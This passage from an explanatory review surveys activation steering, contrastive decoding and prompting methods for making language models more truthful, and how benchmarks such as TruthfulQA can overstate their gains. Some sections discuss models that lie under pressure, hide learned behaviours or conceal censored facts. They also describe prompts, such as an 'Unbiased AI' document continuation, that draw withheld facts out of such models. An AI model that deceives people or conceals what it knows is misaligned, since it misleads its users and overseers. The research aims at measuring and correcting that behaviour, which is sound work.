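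The gain in Llama 1's written answers therefore probably included some surfacing. In that family, the growth in a token's probability between layers seems to have been related to whether the token was true. In most of the later models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, the probabilities of right and wrong answers grew together, so the same rule was just reweighting. The contrast itself doesn't show which kind of model it is being used on, so anyone who wants to use it would first have to test it on questions with known answers.

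## Steering activations toward truth

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations inside the network while the model generates text, and all later layers work from the altered values. It therefore changes the network's computation, whereas contrastive decoding rescores the tokens after that computation has finished. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones along some direction in activation space, pushing the activations along that direction might make the model's answers more truthful.

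### Inference-time intervention

The best-known version comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. It acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention operation in each layer. Each head gathers its own kind of information from the other tokens, and LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them. The method has six steps:

1. Collect answers that people have marked true or false. TruthfulQA supplies 5,918 pairs of a question and a labelled answer.
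2. Run each pair through the model and save every head's output at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each of these heads, take the direction $\theta$ from the average output on false answers to the average output on true ones. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outputs along it.
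6. While the model writes an answer, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every token.

If $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, the attention part of the layer becomes

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h}Q_h\,\big(z_h+\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h\big)$$

Here $z_h$ is the unshifted output of head $h$, and $Q_h$ maps the shifted output back to the dimension of $x_l$. For heads outside the chosen set, $\theta$ is zero. The best settings for LLaMA-7B were $K=48$ and $\alpha=15$, so each chosen head's output moved by fifteen standard deviations.

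The added term is the same at every token and for every question, so adding it takes almost no computation. A developer can also store it permanently in the network's constant terms, which makes it a small edit to the weights rather than an inference-time method.

### Gains and the cost in helpfulness

On Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, the intervention raised the combined TruthfulQA score (true × informative) from 32.5% to 65.1%. The share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, which implies that informativeness fell only from about 99% to 98%. An increase in uninformative answers therefore explains very little of this gain. It explains more of the gain for Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA, where true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%.

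These were small models from 2023, and prompting did better than steering with the same data. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting the labelled examples in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, and combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

Steering also had a much larger effect on the answers LLaMA-7B wrote than on how it ranked answers it was given. In the same comparison, the share of multiple-choice questions on which it ranked a true answer first rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. If steering made true statements more probable in general, the ranking should have improved more.

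Greater strength produces more true answers but also more replies of "I have no comment", so the combined score rises with $\alpha$ at first and then falls. The choice of where to push involves a similar tradeoff. When Li and colleagues selected individual numbers from across the network instead of whole heads, 55.3% of answers were true, compared with 45.1% for whole heads. But the combined score was lower, at 39.2% compared with 42.3%, which implies that informativeness was about 71% rather than 94%. Li and colleagues leave the strength to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or about getting an answer.

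### Reading a direction and using it

The most accurate probe, on a single attention head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of answers correctly, while the model's own written answers scored 30.5%. Li and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the model contains information about truth that its answers don't reflect.

However, the probe's 83% and the model's 30% measure different tasks, since the probe judges a supplied answer and the model has to produce one. About 56% of the labelled answers are false, so a probe that called everything false would already score 56%. The random split also seems to have been by answer rather than by question. If so, the probe was often trained on other answers to the same question. Even allowing for this, its accuracy is well above 56%, but it is evidence of a much smaller gap than 83% against 30%.

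A direction that separates true answers from false ones need not be one that the network uses. To test this, Li and colleagues pushed LLaMA-7B along several directions, each at its best strength:

| Direction | True × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, sign chosen with labels | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Average of false answers to average of true ones | 42.3% |

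Steering the model along the probe's direction, which was fitted to classify answers, worked only slightly better than steering along a random one. The direction between the average activations for true and false answers worked best, and later methods mostly use some form of this difference.

### Other ways to find a direction

Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering in 2023. They find an honesty direction by comparing instructions instead of answers. In each of the 306 pairs in one of their datasets, the user asks for accurate information in one text and false information in the other. Both texts then give the same reply, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. Since the replies are identical, any difference in their activations comes from the instruction. The method doesn't require anyone to mark individual answers as true or false.

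One variant of steering trains a small set of extra weights to reproduce the shift in activations, so it is not strictly an inference-time method. Ren and colleagues tried it on MASK, their benchmark of prompts that pressure a model to contradict its beliefs. Honesty rose by 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 13.1% for Llama-2-13B. A plain instruction to be honest and truthful raised it by 12.2% and 8.8%, respectively, but the models still sometimes lied with either method.

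Contrastive activation addition, by Nina Panickssery and colleagues, needs pairs of replies to the same question, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations for pair $i$ at one layer, the steering vector is

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i^+-a_i^-)$$

The program adds a multiple of $v$ to the layer's whole activation vector instead of to selected heads. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that such methods usually need less data than further training does.

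All of these add the same vector whether or not an activation needs correcting. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer selectively. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model replied under one instruction to report truthfully and another to deflect. A classifier trained on the two sets of activations gives a direction $\hat v$ and a boundary $m$. At each token, the program measures the activation's position along the direction, $\rho=h\cdot\hat v$, and acts only on the dishonest side:

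$$h'=h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v\quad\text{if }\rho<m$$

This moves the activation to a target position $s$ typical of honest replies. A second version reflects the activation across the boundary, so an activation just short of the boundary barely moves.

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, learn a direction that varies with the activation. They fit a curved probe, $f(x)=x^\top Wx+w^\top x+b$, to labelled examples and push along its slope:

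$$x'=x+\alpha(2Wx+w)$$

If the activations for true and false answers spread out the same way, $W$ is zero and the push is a fixed vector again. If they spread differently, a fixed vector pushes some activations too far and others not far enough. The curved version matched or beat fixed vectors on truthfulness, refusing requests and avoiding flattery. It needs the same kind of labels as Li and colleagues' method.

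### What the direction represents

A vector fitted to true and false answers may represent something that only correlates with truth in the data. Researchers have suggested at least four such correlates.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that a direction in a model's activations can represent truth itself, at least for simple factual statements. They found directions that separated true statements from false ones, and could change a model's verdict by pushing its activations along them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used the same kind of directions on several models and reversed nearly all verdicts of "true" or "false", except in Qwen, where success depended on the dataset. This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's judgments rather than just correlate with them. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because a direction that only made the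 model more likely to reply "true" would have the same effect. The directions also shifted when the researchers added context to the statement.

The direction could also mark what people commonly believe. Levinstein and Herrmann raised this worry about probes trained on uncontroversial statements, for which truth and common belief coincide. Training on TruthfulQA creates nearly the reverse problem, because its false answers are things people often say. A direction fitted to them could point away from popular claims rather than toward true ones. Ordinary trivia gives a rough test, because the popular answer there is usually right. When Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions to TriviaQA, accuracy rose slightly, from 89.6% to 91.1%, whereas a direction that simply opposed popular answers should have lowered it.

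Nitish Joshi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns a truthful persona. Its training text comes from both careful and careless writers, and those who are right about one topic tend to be right about others, so a model that predicts text well should learn to infer which kind of writer it is imitating. They reported as evidence that a probe can predict whether an answer will be true before the model writes it, and that training on true answers about some topics improves answers about others.

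The persona account explains why so few examples are enough to find a useful direction, since they only have to identify a kind of writer. It also explains why a direction based on instructions to be honest could affect popular misconceptions, even though the model isn't trying to deceive anyone when it repeats them. *CtrlA* (2024), citing Zou and colleagues, reports that honesty steering reduces both deliberate lies and the kind of errors TruthfulQA tests for.

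The persona and truth accounts are compatible, because a model can imitate a careful writer only if it has learned what careful writers say. They predict different answers where careful writers are generally wrong and the model has learned the correct answer. TruthfulQA cannot test such cases, because trusted published sources support its reference answers.

Finally, the direction may partly encode a tendency to hedge. This would fit the increase in "I have no comment" replies at high strength and Vicuna's loss of informativeness. But hedging cannot be the whole explanation, given Alpaca's result. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also reports a newer method that raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while over 96% of its answers remained informative.

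An honesty direction may also respond to uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes an example from Zou and colleagues in which a model truthfully reported a grade of D−, but their honesty measure dipped at the letter. The model had given D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. Zou and colleagues concluded that it had been considering a lie, but a model that was unsure of the grade could have produced the same probabilities.

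On present evidence, the persona account explains the most results. Hedging probably contributes at high steering strength, and there is some reason to think the vectors also contain more direct information about truth.

### Transfer to new datasets and negated sentences

Besides trivia, Li and colleagues tested their directions on two other benchmarks without changing any settings. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The Natural Questions test only required the model to prefer the right answer to one plausible false answer written by GPT-4, so even the steered model's score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gains are encouraging but far smaller than those on TruthfulQA.

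Directions for detecting lies have transferred less reliably. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes it tested reversed on at least one new dataset, scoring honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Steering along such a direction could make a model less honest on the new material. More training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models to detect lies, but these barely beat models that were only prompted when tested on new kinds of lie.

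The two-dimensional signal for truth, which may explain why some probes fail on negated sentences, also shows how a reversal can happen. As *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) summarises it, the signal combines a general direction, $g$, with one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, $s$. A simple model of the activation is

$$a=\mu+\tau g+\tau p\,s$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative sentences and $-1$ for negated ones. If all the training sentences are affirmative, the difference between true and false averages points along $g+s$. For a negated sentence, the part of the activation that depends on truth is $\tau(g-s)$. If $g$ and $s$ are at right angles, its projection on the fitted direction is

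$$\tau(g-s)\cdot(g+s)=\tau\big(|g|^2-|s|^2\big)$$

When $s$ is longer than $g$, this has the wrong sign, and the probe classifies negated sentences backwards. That would explain the below-chance scores Levinstein and Herrmann found. Steering along $g+s$ has the same weakness, because on a negated sentence the $g$ part pushes toward truth while the $s$ part pushes toward the pattern of a false negation. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences cancels $s$ and leaves $g$.

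### What the labels bring in

Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of the data they used to find the directions, so the labels did not directly supply the answers, but they still carried information about the kind of test. On TruthfulQA, the answer that first comes to mind is usually a misconception. Someone who knew only this could raise the score by telling the model to distrust the obvious reply, and a vector fitted to the benchmark may have the same effect. Many of the benchmark's true answers are also denials, such as that nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles, so the vector could make denials more likely in general.

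Steering helps only on questions like those it was fitted to, which probably partly explains why the gains are large on TruthfulQA and small elsewhere. When Sun fitted methods to other data and tested them on an instruction-tuned model, none of them beat replacing greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.3.

The labels also reflect their writers' judgments about disputed cases, such as the answers in TruthfulQA's key that outside checkers rejected. None of the six steps checks whether the labels are right. A censor could label approved claims true and forbidden ones false, follow the same procedure, and get a vector that pushes a model toward the approved claims.

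Li and colleagues report that as few as 40 labelled samples are enough to find useful heads and directions, and that more data soon stops helping. Forty yes-or-no labels contain at most 40 bits of information, far too little to specify true answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so most of the facts in the improved answers must have come from the weights. The labels mainly select which of the model's existing tendencies to strengthen, and even a few bits can greatly affect that selection.

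A direction based on instructions requires fewer judgments about particular facts, but someone still has to decide what counts as an honest instruction and which texts to use. Herbster and colleagues also had to specify what an honest reply must disclose in each scenario.

### Reliability across prompts and models

A steering vector that works on average may fail on a particular prompt. Braun studied contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about personality and behaviour. Earlier work had found that some of these behaviours responded well to steering and others hardly at all, and that on some prompts the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

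Steering was more likely to work when the differences $a_i^+-a_i^-$ pointed in similar directions and when the resulting vector separated the two sets of activations well. A developer can check both before steering. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

He also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. His datasets mostly concern traits other than truthfulness. If the same holds for truth, several distinct directions may have similar effects, so the phrase "the truth direction" is misleading.

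Herbster and colleagues report much stronger results, using Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They attribute earlier failures to poor training pairs and to steering at the wrong layer. The best layer was about 30% of the way through Llama and 50% of the way through Qwen, so it has to be found separately for each model. The table combines their results for Llama with some from their accompanying post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

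| Llama-3.3-70B | No steering | Every token | Selective, to a target | Selective, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won against lying players | 49% | not reported | 95% | 80% |
| Wins against the unsteered model on ordinary tasks | 50% | about 9% | about 9% | about 42% |

The games are rounds of Among Us, in which two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors. With the target method, the crew won 95% of the games, but that method also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks, so some impostors may have lost because they played badly rather than because they were honest. With the mirrored method, the crew won 80%. That figure is more convincing because the model kept most of its ability.

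The MASK benchmark counts an evasive reply as not lying, so a vector that made the model more evasive would raise its score. MASK also measures honesty rather than truthfulness, so a higher score does not mean that the model's beliefs are more accurate.

Herbster and colleagues took the vector from the original Llama, but it also worked on a copy that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice, which had made the copy behave badly in general. The vector raised the copy's honesty on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4%. The rate of misaligned responses fell only partway, from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. In their post, they estimated about a 60% chance that such vectors still work after realistic further training.

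### Models trained to conceal

It is hard to establish that a model knows the truth about an ordinary misconception, so models trained to hide facts offer a clearer test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often refuse or make false claims when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly.

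The test had 90 questions and over 1,500 reference facts. The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these topics, and a second model checked them. Casademunt and colleagues tried instructions to be honest, several unusual prompts, two kinds of steering vector and further training. Almost all the methods brought out more true information than the baseline, but steering was not among the strongest.

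Two of the best methods were prompts. One preceded the sensitive question with 16 others and the same model's correct answers to them. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored "Chinese AI" evaded the question and an "Unbiased AI" then began to reply. The model wrote that reply, including much of the information it normally withheld. Both prompts also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

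This is some of the clearest evidence of surfacing. The prompts and training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the recovered facts must have come from the weights. Ten ordinary responses per question from the smaller Qwen model together contained 26% of the facts. After the model was trained on unrelated examples of honesty, ten responses contained 73%. Although this training changes the weights, the result shows how much knowledge was there for an inference-time method to find.

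The success of "Unbiased AI" fits the persona account well. The earlier questions and answers probably work in another way, because replacing them with unrelated chat also made the model noticeably more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long conversation weakens the model's tendency to refuse. If so, a method can make a model more truthful by disrupting concealment, without strengthening any representation of truth.

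They also trained probes on pairs like the blue whale one and used them to detect false answers about censored topics. The probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own response on the smaller Qwen model, but worse on the larger one. This transfer from harmless facts to political censorship is fairly strong evidence that the activations still show when the model's answer contradicts its knowledge.

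In a broader comparison of honesty methods, steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and training. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, Anthropic researchers tested the methods on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. Training on unrelated honest replies raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%.

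Herbster and colleagues dispute that conclusion with results from AuditBench, in which an automated investigator tries to discover a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. On the models hardest to question, investigators succeeded in 42 to 44% of cases without steering, 35 to 39% with an older honesty vector, and 83 to 91% with the new selective methods. Since the older vector did slightly worse than no steering, the choice of training data and layer clearly matters. But these scores measure whether the investigator found the hidden behaviour, not how many of the model's answers were true.

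Tests of this kind assume that the model still believes what it was trained to deny. Cooney examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence of this for most of them. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the claim automatically. If a method fails to extract the truth from such a model, we learn little about the method, because there might be no hidden belief to extract. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reduce this problem. They learn to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it, so their behaviour shows that they have the information. Censored models give similar evidence when they answer a forbidden question correctly.

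## Which gains survive controlled tests

The gains described so far come from experiments with different models, judges and baselines, so it is hard to tell which methods would improve a current chatbot. Sun compared 15 of these methods under the same conditions, using five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The three benchmarks were TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, and HaluEval QA, which gives a right answer and a hallucinated one for each question.

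### How a gain can be an artifact

Sun's main example is a learned adapter, a small network trained to adjust a model's token scores while the model's weights stay fixed. With the adapter, the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose 7.5 points under lenient conditions but fell 2.0 points under strict ones.

Most of the difference came from the training data. The adapter that gained 7.5 points was trained on data that overlapped with 27% of the benchmark. When Sun trained it on HaluEval instead, it gained 1.0 point on 100 TruthfulQA questions. In a second experiment with the same degree of overlap, however, the adapter scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding. Sun treats both results as signs of contamination, but memorised answers should raise a score, so the size of the contamination effect is uncertain.

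The choice of judge mattered more. Sun had language models grade the answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave the greedy answers a score of 59% with one prompt and 83% with a prompt that included a scoring rubric, while Qwen-235B gave them 70%. The adapter raised the score by 1 point with Llama's first prompt, but lowered it by 3 points with the rubric prompt and by 21 points with Qwen.

A new method may also do no better than a trivial change in decoding. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 instead of decoding greedily gained 2.0 points on the same 100 questions, twice as much as the adapter. Yin and colleagues use an example from image models to show how a poor baseline can make a method look better than it is. Asked whether a picture contained a phone, a model assigned 91.2% probability to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Plain sampling would get this wrong about one time in eleven. A plausibility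 cutoff at a tenth of the top probability (9.1%) removes "yes", so the answer is always right with or without the method's contrast step.

A change in style can be mistaken for a gain in truthfulness. When Sun compared only answers of similar length, the adapter's 1.0-point gain fell to 0.5. When Sun left out refusals, the gain became a loss of 2.2 points.

Finally, 100 questions are too few to measure effects of this size. Self-refinement gained 12.0 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817. Changing the random seed alone moved scores by about 1.3 points. The adapter's final loss of 2.0 points has a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +1.1, so the strict test rules out a gain of 7.5 points but does not show that the adapter does harm.

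### Token-level methods on an instruction-tuned model

The table gives Sun's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 TruthfulQA questions. For DoLa and inference-time intervention, it shows the best setting tested.

| Method | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| Temperature 0.3 | not reported | not reported | 61% |
| DoLa | 65% | 67% | 58% |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |
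| Inference-time intervention | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Adapter on token scores | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Adapter on activations | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 59% | 57% | 49% |
| Self-refinement | 75% | 83% | 71% |

None of the methods that act on tokens or activations beat the small change in temperature. The adapter on token scores altered about 15% of the tokens, but just over half of those were function words such as "the", and the changes were spread evenly across the answer, so it does not seem to have learned where factual errors occur. Sun trained 43 versions of the adapter, which all scored within four points of one another.

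Sun also varied the strength of the contrast in contrastive decoding. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of true answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%. Sun concludes that the contrast makes the model more cautious rather than more accurate. Among the informative answers, though, the share that were true rose from 87% to 95%. This may be because the model avoided questions it would have got wrong. Testing this would require letting the original model decline equally often. The weakest contrast also produced more answers that were both true and informative than greedy decoding did (66% against about 60%), so a mild contrast may have helped a little.

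The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. Sun had to rewrite DoLa and inference-time intervention because the original code did not support Llama 3. Sun tested intervention strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas Li and colleagues found that 15 worked best for LLaMA-7B. If the two scales are comparable, Sun never tested inference-time intervention near its best setting.

### Reasoning and rewriting

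Methods that have the model write more before its final answer did better. The next table shows changes from greedy decoding, in percentage points.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, adapter on token scores | −2.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-refinement | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter on token scores | +3.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
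| Qwen2.5-7B, self-refinement | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on TruthfulQA, where greedy decoding already scored 76.1%.

Llama's 12-point gain from chain of thought on TruthfulQA is less secure than it looks in the table, because it may come from only 200 questions. Sun's full-scale comparison covers greedy decoding, the temperature change, the adapter and self-refinement, but not chain of thought. The score for chain of thought, 73.0%, matches the one from a 200-question experiment. In that experiment, self-refinement gained 12.5 points, or 25 questions. On all 817 questions, it corrected 68 answers and made 43 correct ones wrong, again a net gain of 25. If the 200 questions were part of the 817 and nothing else changed, self-refinement gained nothing on the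 other 617. The smaller set may have been unusually favourable, and the gain from chain of thought could also shrink on the full set. The gains from chain of thought on the other two benchmarks do not depend on those questions.

On the same 200 questions, Llama scored 73.5% whether it criticised its answer before revising it or rewrote the answer with no criticism. It scored 73.0% when it reasoned once before answering. The gain probably didn't come from the model's ability to find its own mistakes. A second attempt gives the model more computation and a draft to work from, and both can help it recall facts.

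Sun also asked the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences. It scored 75.0%, with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. The gain from reasoning therefore cannot be due to longer answers, but it might be due to shorter ones, which contain fewer statements that could be false. Asking for short answers without reasoning would have been a useful control.

These results come from one author and mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Self-refinement gained 13 points on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 3 on the 8-billion one and 6 on the 1-billion one. Sun interprets this as improvement with size, but that interpretation depends on a single large model.

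### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

Even a carefully controlled experiment depends on what its benchmark measures. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. For example, one question's options include that the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong. Picking the option least like the others also works well. A working version of the decision tree scored 66.6%, while random guessing scores 22.4%.

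A model can use this shortcut only if it sees all the options together. The benchmark's original scoring presents each option separately, so the shortcut doesn't explain the gains that DoLa and inference-time intervention showed under that scoring.

The TruthfulQA team responded in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the team took as a sign that models had not been getting useful clues from the extra options. But random guessing scores 50% with two options and much less with five or six, so scores should rise even if models had been using those clues.

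Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found a different shortcut in the new version. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including its length, hedging words and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the accompanying web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a classifier built from a small language model that reached 83% accuracy without the questions.

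Some of this is unavoidable in a test about misconceptions, because the right reply to a myth is often "no". It is a bigger problem for methods fitted to TruthfulQA, which may learn to recognise denials instead of truth. To test this, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the *false* answer had the features typical of true ones, then trained probes on the representations of nine language models. With Llama-3.2-3B, a probe trained on all of TruthfulQA chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the new pairs. A probe trained on 476 pairs with most of the surface pattern removed scored 45.0%. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models. But 45.0% is still below chance, and the cleaned data made no consistent difference on naturally written pairs, so cleaning weakened a misleading cue without making the probes better at detecting truth.

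The pattern is much stronger in HaluEval QA, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and right answers 2.3. Sun trained the learned adapters on HaluEval to keep TruthfulQA questions out of their training. An adapter that learned from the contrast between right and wrong answers could have learned to prefer short ones. If so, its failure on TruthfulQA would be weak evidence against adapters trained on better data.

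The benchmark is also dated. Lin and colleagues dropped questions that their target model, GPT-3 (2020), consistently answered correctly, so the remaining questions reflect that model's weaknesses. They also warned that some of these questions might exploit weaknesses other than imitating people. *HalluLens* (2025), a newer hallucination benchmark, notes that the original automatic judge is no longer available. Researchers now use various replacements, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Da Silva and colleagues left written answers out of their tests of DoLa for this reason.

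Newer benchmarks mostly measure other things, such as recall of facts (SimpleQA-Verified and WikiProfile), guessing instead of declining to answer (AA-Omniscience) or honesty under pressure (MASK). None of these four is designed around popular misconceptions, so a method could do well on all of them without correcting imitative falsehoods.

### Did later training absorb the gains?

Even without DoLa, instruction-tuned models score much higher than the base models on which researchers first tested it. Sun suggests that their training has already produced much of the improvement that adjusting token probabilities can bring, and that fixing the remaining errors requires reasoning.

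Later training raises TruthfulQA scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a truthfulness score of 32.7 for a Llama 2 base model, 56.6 after instruction tuning, and 69.3 after further training on preferences between pairs of responses. A separate factuality score rose only from 52.0 to 55.3. Training therefore seems to have changed which answers the model gave much more than what it knew, and steering is meant to do the same. Preference training on only TruthfulQA's own questions gave a truthfulness score of 55.7, slightly less than instruction tuning, so exposure to the test questions probably does not explain the gain.

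How much an inference-time method improves truthfulness depends on the model's training data. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on different preference data scored between 47 and 61 on TruthfulQA, so some instruction-tuned models have much more room to improve than others.

For DoLa, however, the explanation fails a direct test. In Da Silva and colleagues' experiments, OLMo 7B and Llama 1 7B initially chose the true answer on almost the same share of TruthfulQA questions (25% and 26%), so they had about equal room to improve. Neither model was instruction-tuned, yet DoLa improved only Llama 1. In OLMo, the probabilities of right and wrong answers already rose at the same layer after 100 billion tokens of training, long before any instruction tuning would begin. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training stages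 but did not find one.

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports another reason for DoLa's weak effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early layer that DoLa subtracts spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Its entropy was 11.75, compared with 11.76 for a perfectly even spread over about 128,000 tokens. DoLa therefore subtracts nearly the same number from every token's score, which leaves the ranking of tokens almost unchanged.

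Yu and colleagues instead took the weak prediction from the same model with several middle layers removed. This raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 88.9% to 92.8% and of informative answers from 42.0% to 85.2%, so an instruction-tuned model can still gain a lot. But they chose which layers to remove by measuring the effect on TruthfulQA questions, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%. The method may have done more to stop this model from declining TruthfulQA questions than to reduce its factual errors in general.

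Steering also works on instruction-tuned models when researchers fit it to TruthfulQA. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan et al., 2025) applied inference-time intervention to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of true answers rose from 66.8% to 94.5%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 80.6%. Even if the judge counted every uninformative answer as true, the share of true answers among informative ones rose from about 67% to 93%, so added caution explains only part of the gain. On six other multiple-choice benchmarks, the intervention raised average accuracy by 0.7 points.

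In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose which attention heads to steer with a better method and improved on the original intervention by an average of 20% in relative terms. They fitted the method on 326 TruthfulQA questions, tuned it on 82 and tested it on the other 409. This split rules out gains from memorising answers, but not gains from learning that true answers in this benchmark are often denials. They also report that the chosen heads worked on other sets of questions without refitting, which is better evidence of a general effect.

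Instruction tuning does not remove the internal signal that steering relies on. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The internal directions separating true statements from false ones were very similar before and after tuning. For Llama, steering the tuned model with the base model's direction changed its true-or-false judgments about as well as steering with its own. The models judged simple statements rather than writing answers to misleading questions, so the result does not show that steering with this signal would make a chatbot more truthful.

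Later training probably already provides part of the gain that steering once produced on popular misconceptions, since both change which answers a model tends to give. That does not explain why DoLa failed on models with as much room to improve as Llama 1. For steering, the choice of fitting data seems to matter more than whether the model is instruction-tuned. A cleaner test would apply one method to the same model before and after instruction tuning, with the same judge and with fitting data from outside the benchmark. Sun lists the base version of Llama-3-8B among the study's five models, but none of the tables compares it with the tuned version.

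## Can a source establish its own reliability?

A person who doubts a source normally checks it against another one, but sometimes there is no other source, or every other source raises the same doubt. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, and just as absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning can be trusted, as Descartes had tried to do. Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular if it relies on a source to show that the same source is reliable. Much of the recent debate about such arguments uses the example of a fuel gauge.

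### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel published the example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has no reason to believe either that it is reliable or that it isn't. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. She reasons as follows:

1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because of this reading, she believes that the tank is full.
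3. She puts the two together and infers that the reading is correct.
4. She does the same on later days. When the gauge reads "¼", she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts that reading as correct too.
5. After ten days, she notes that every reading has been correct and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Roxanne would have recorded the same perfect score even if the gauge had been broken, because she took each belief about the tank from the gauge. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* contrasts this with an independent check, such as measuring the fuel with a dipstick.

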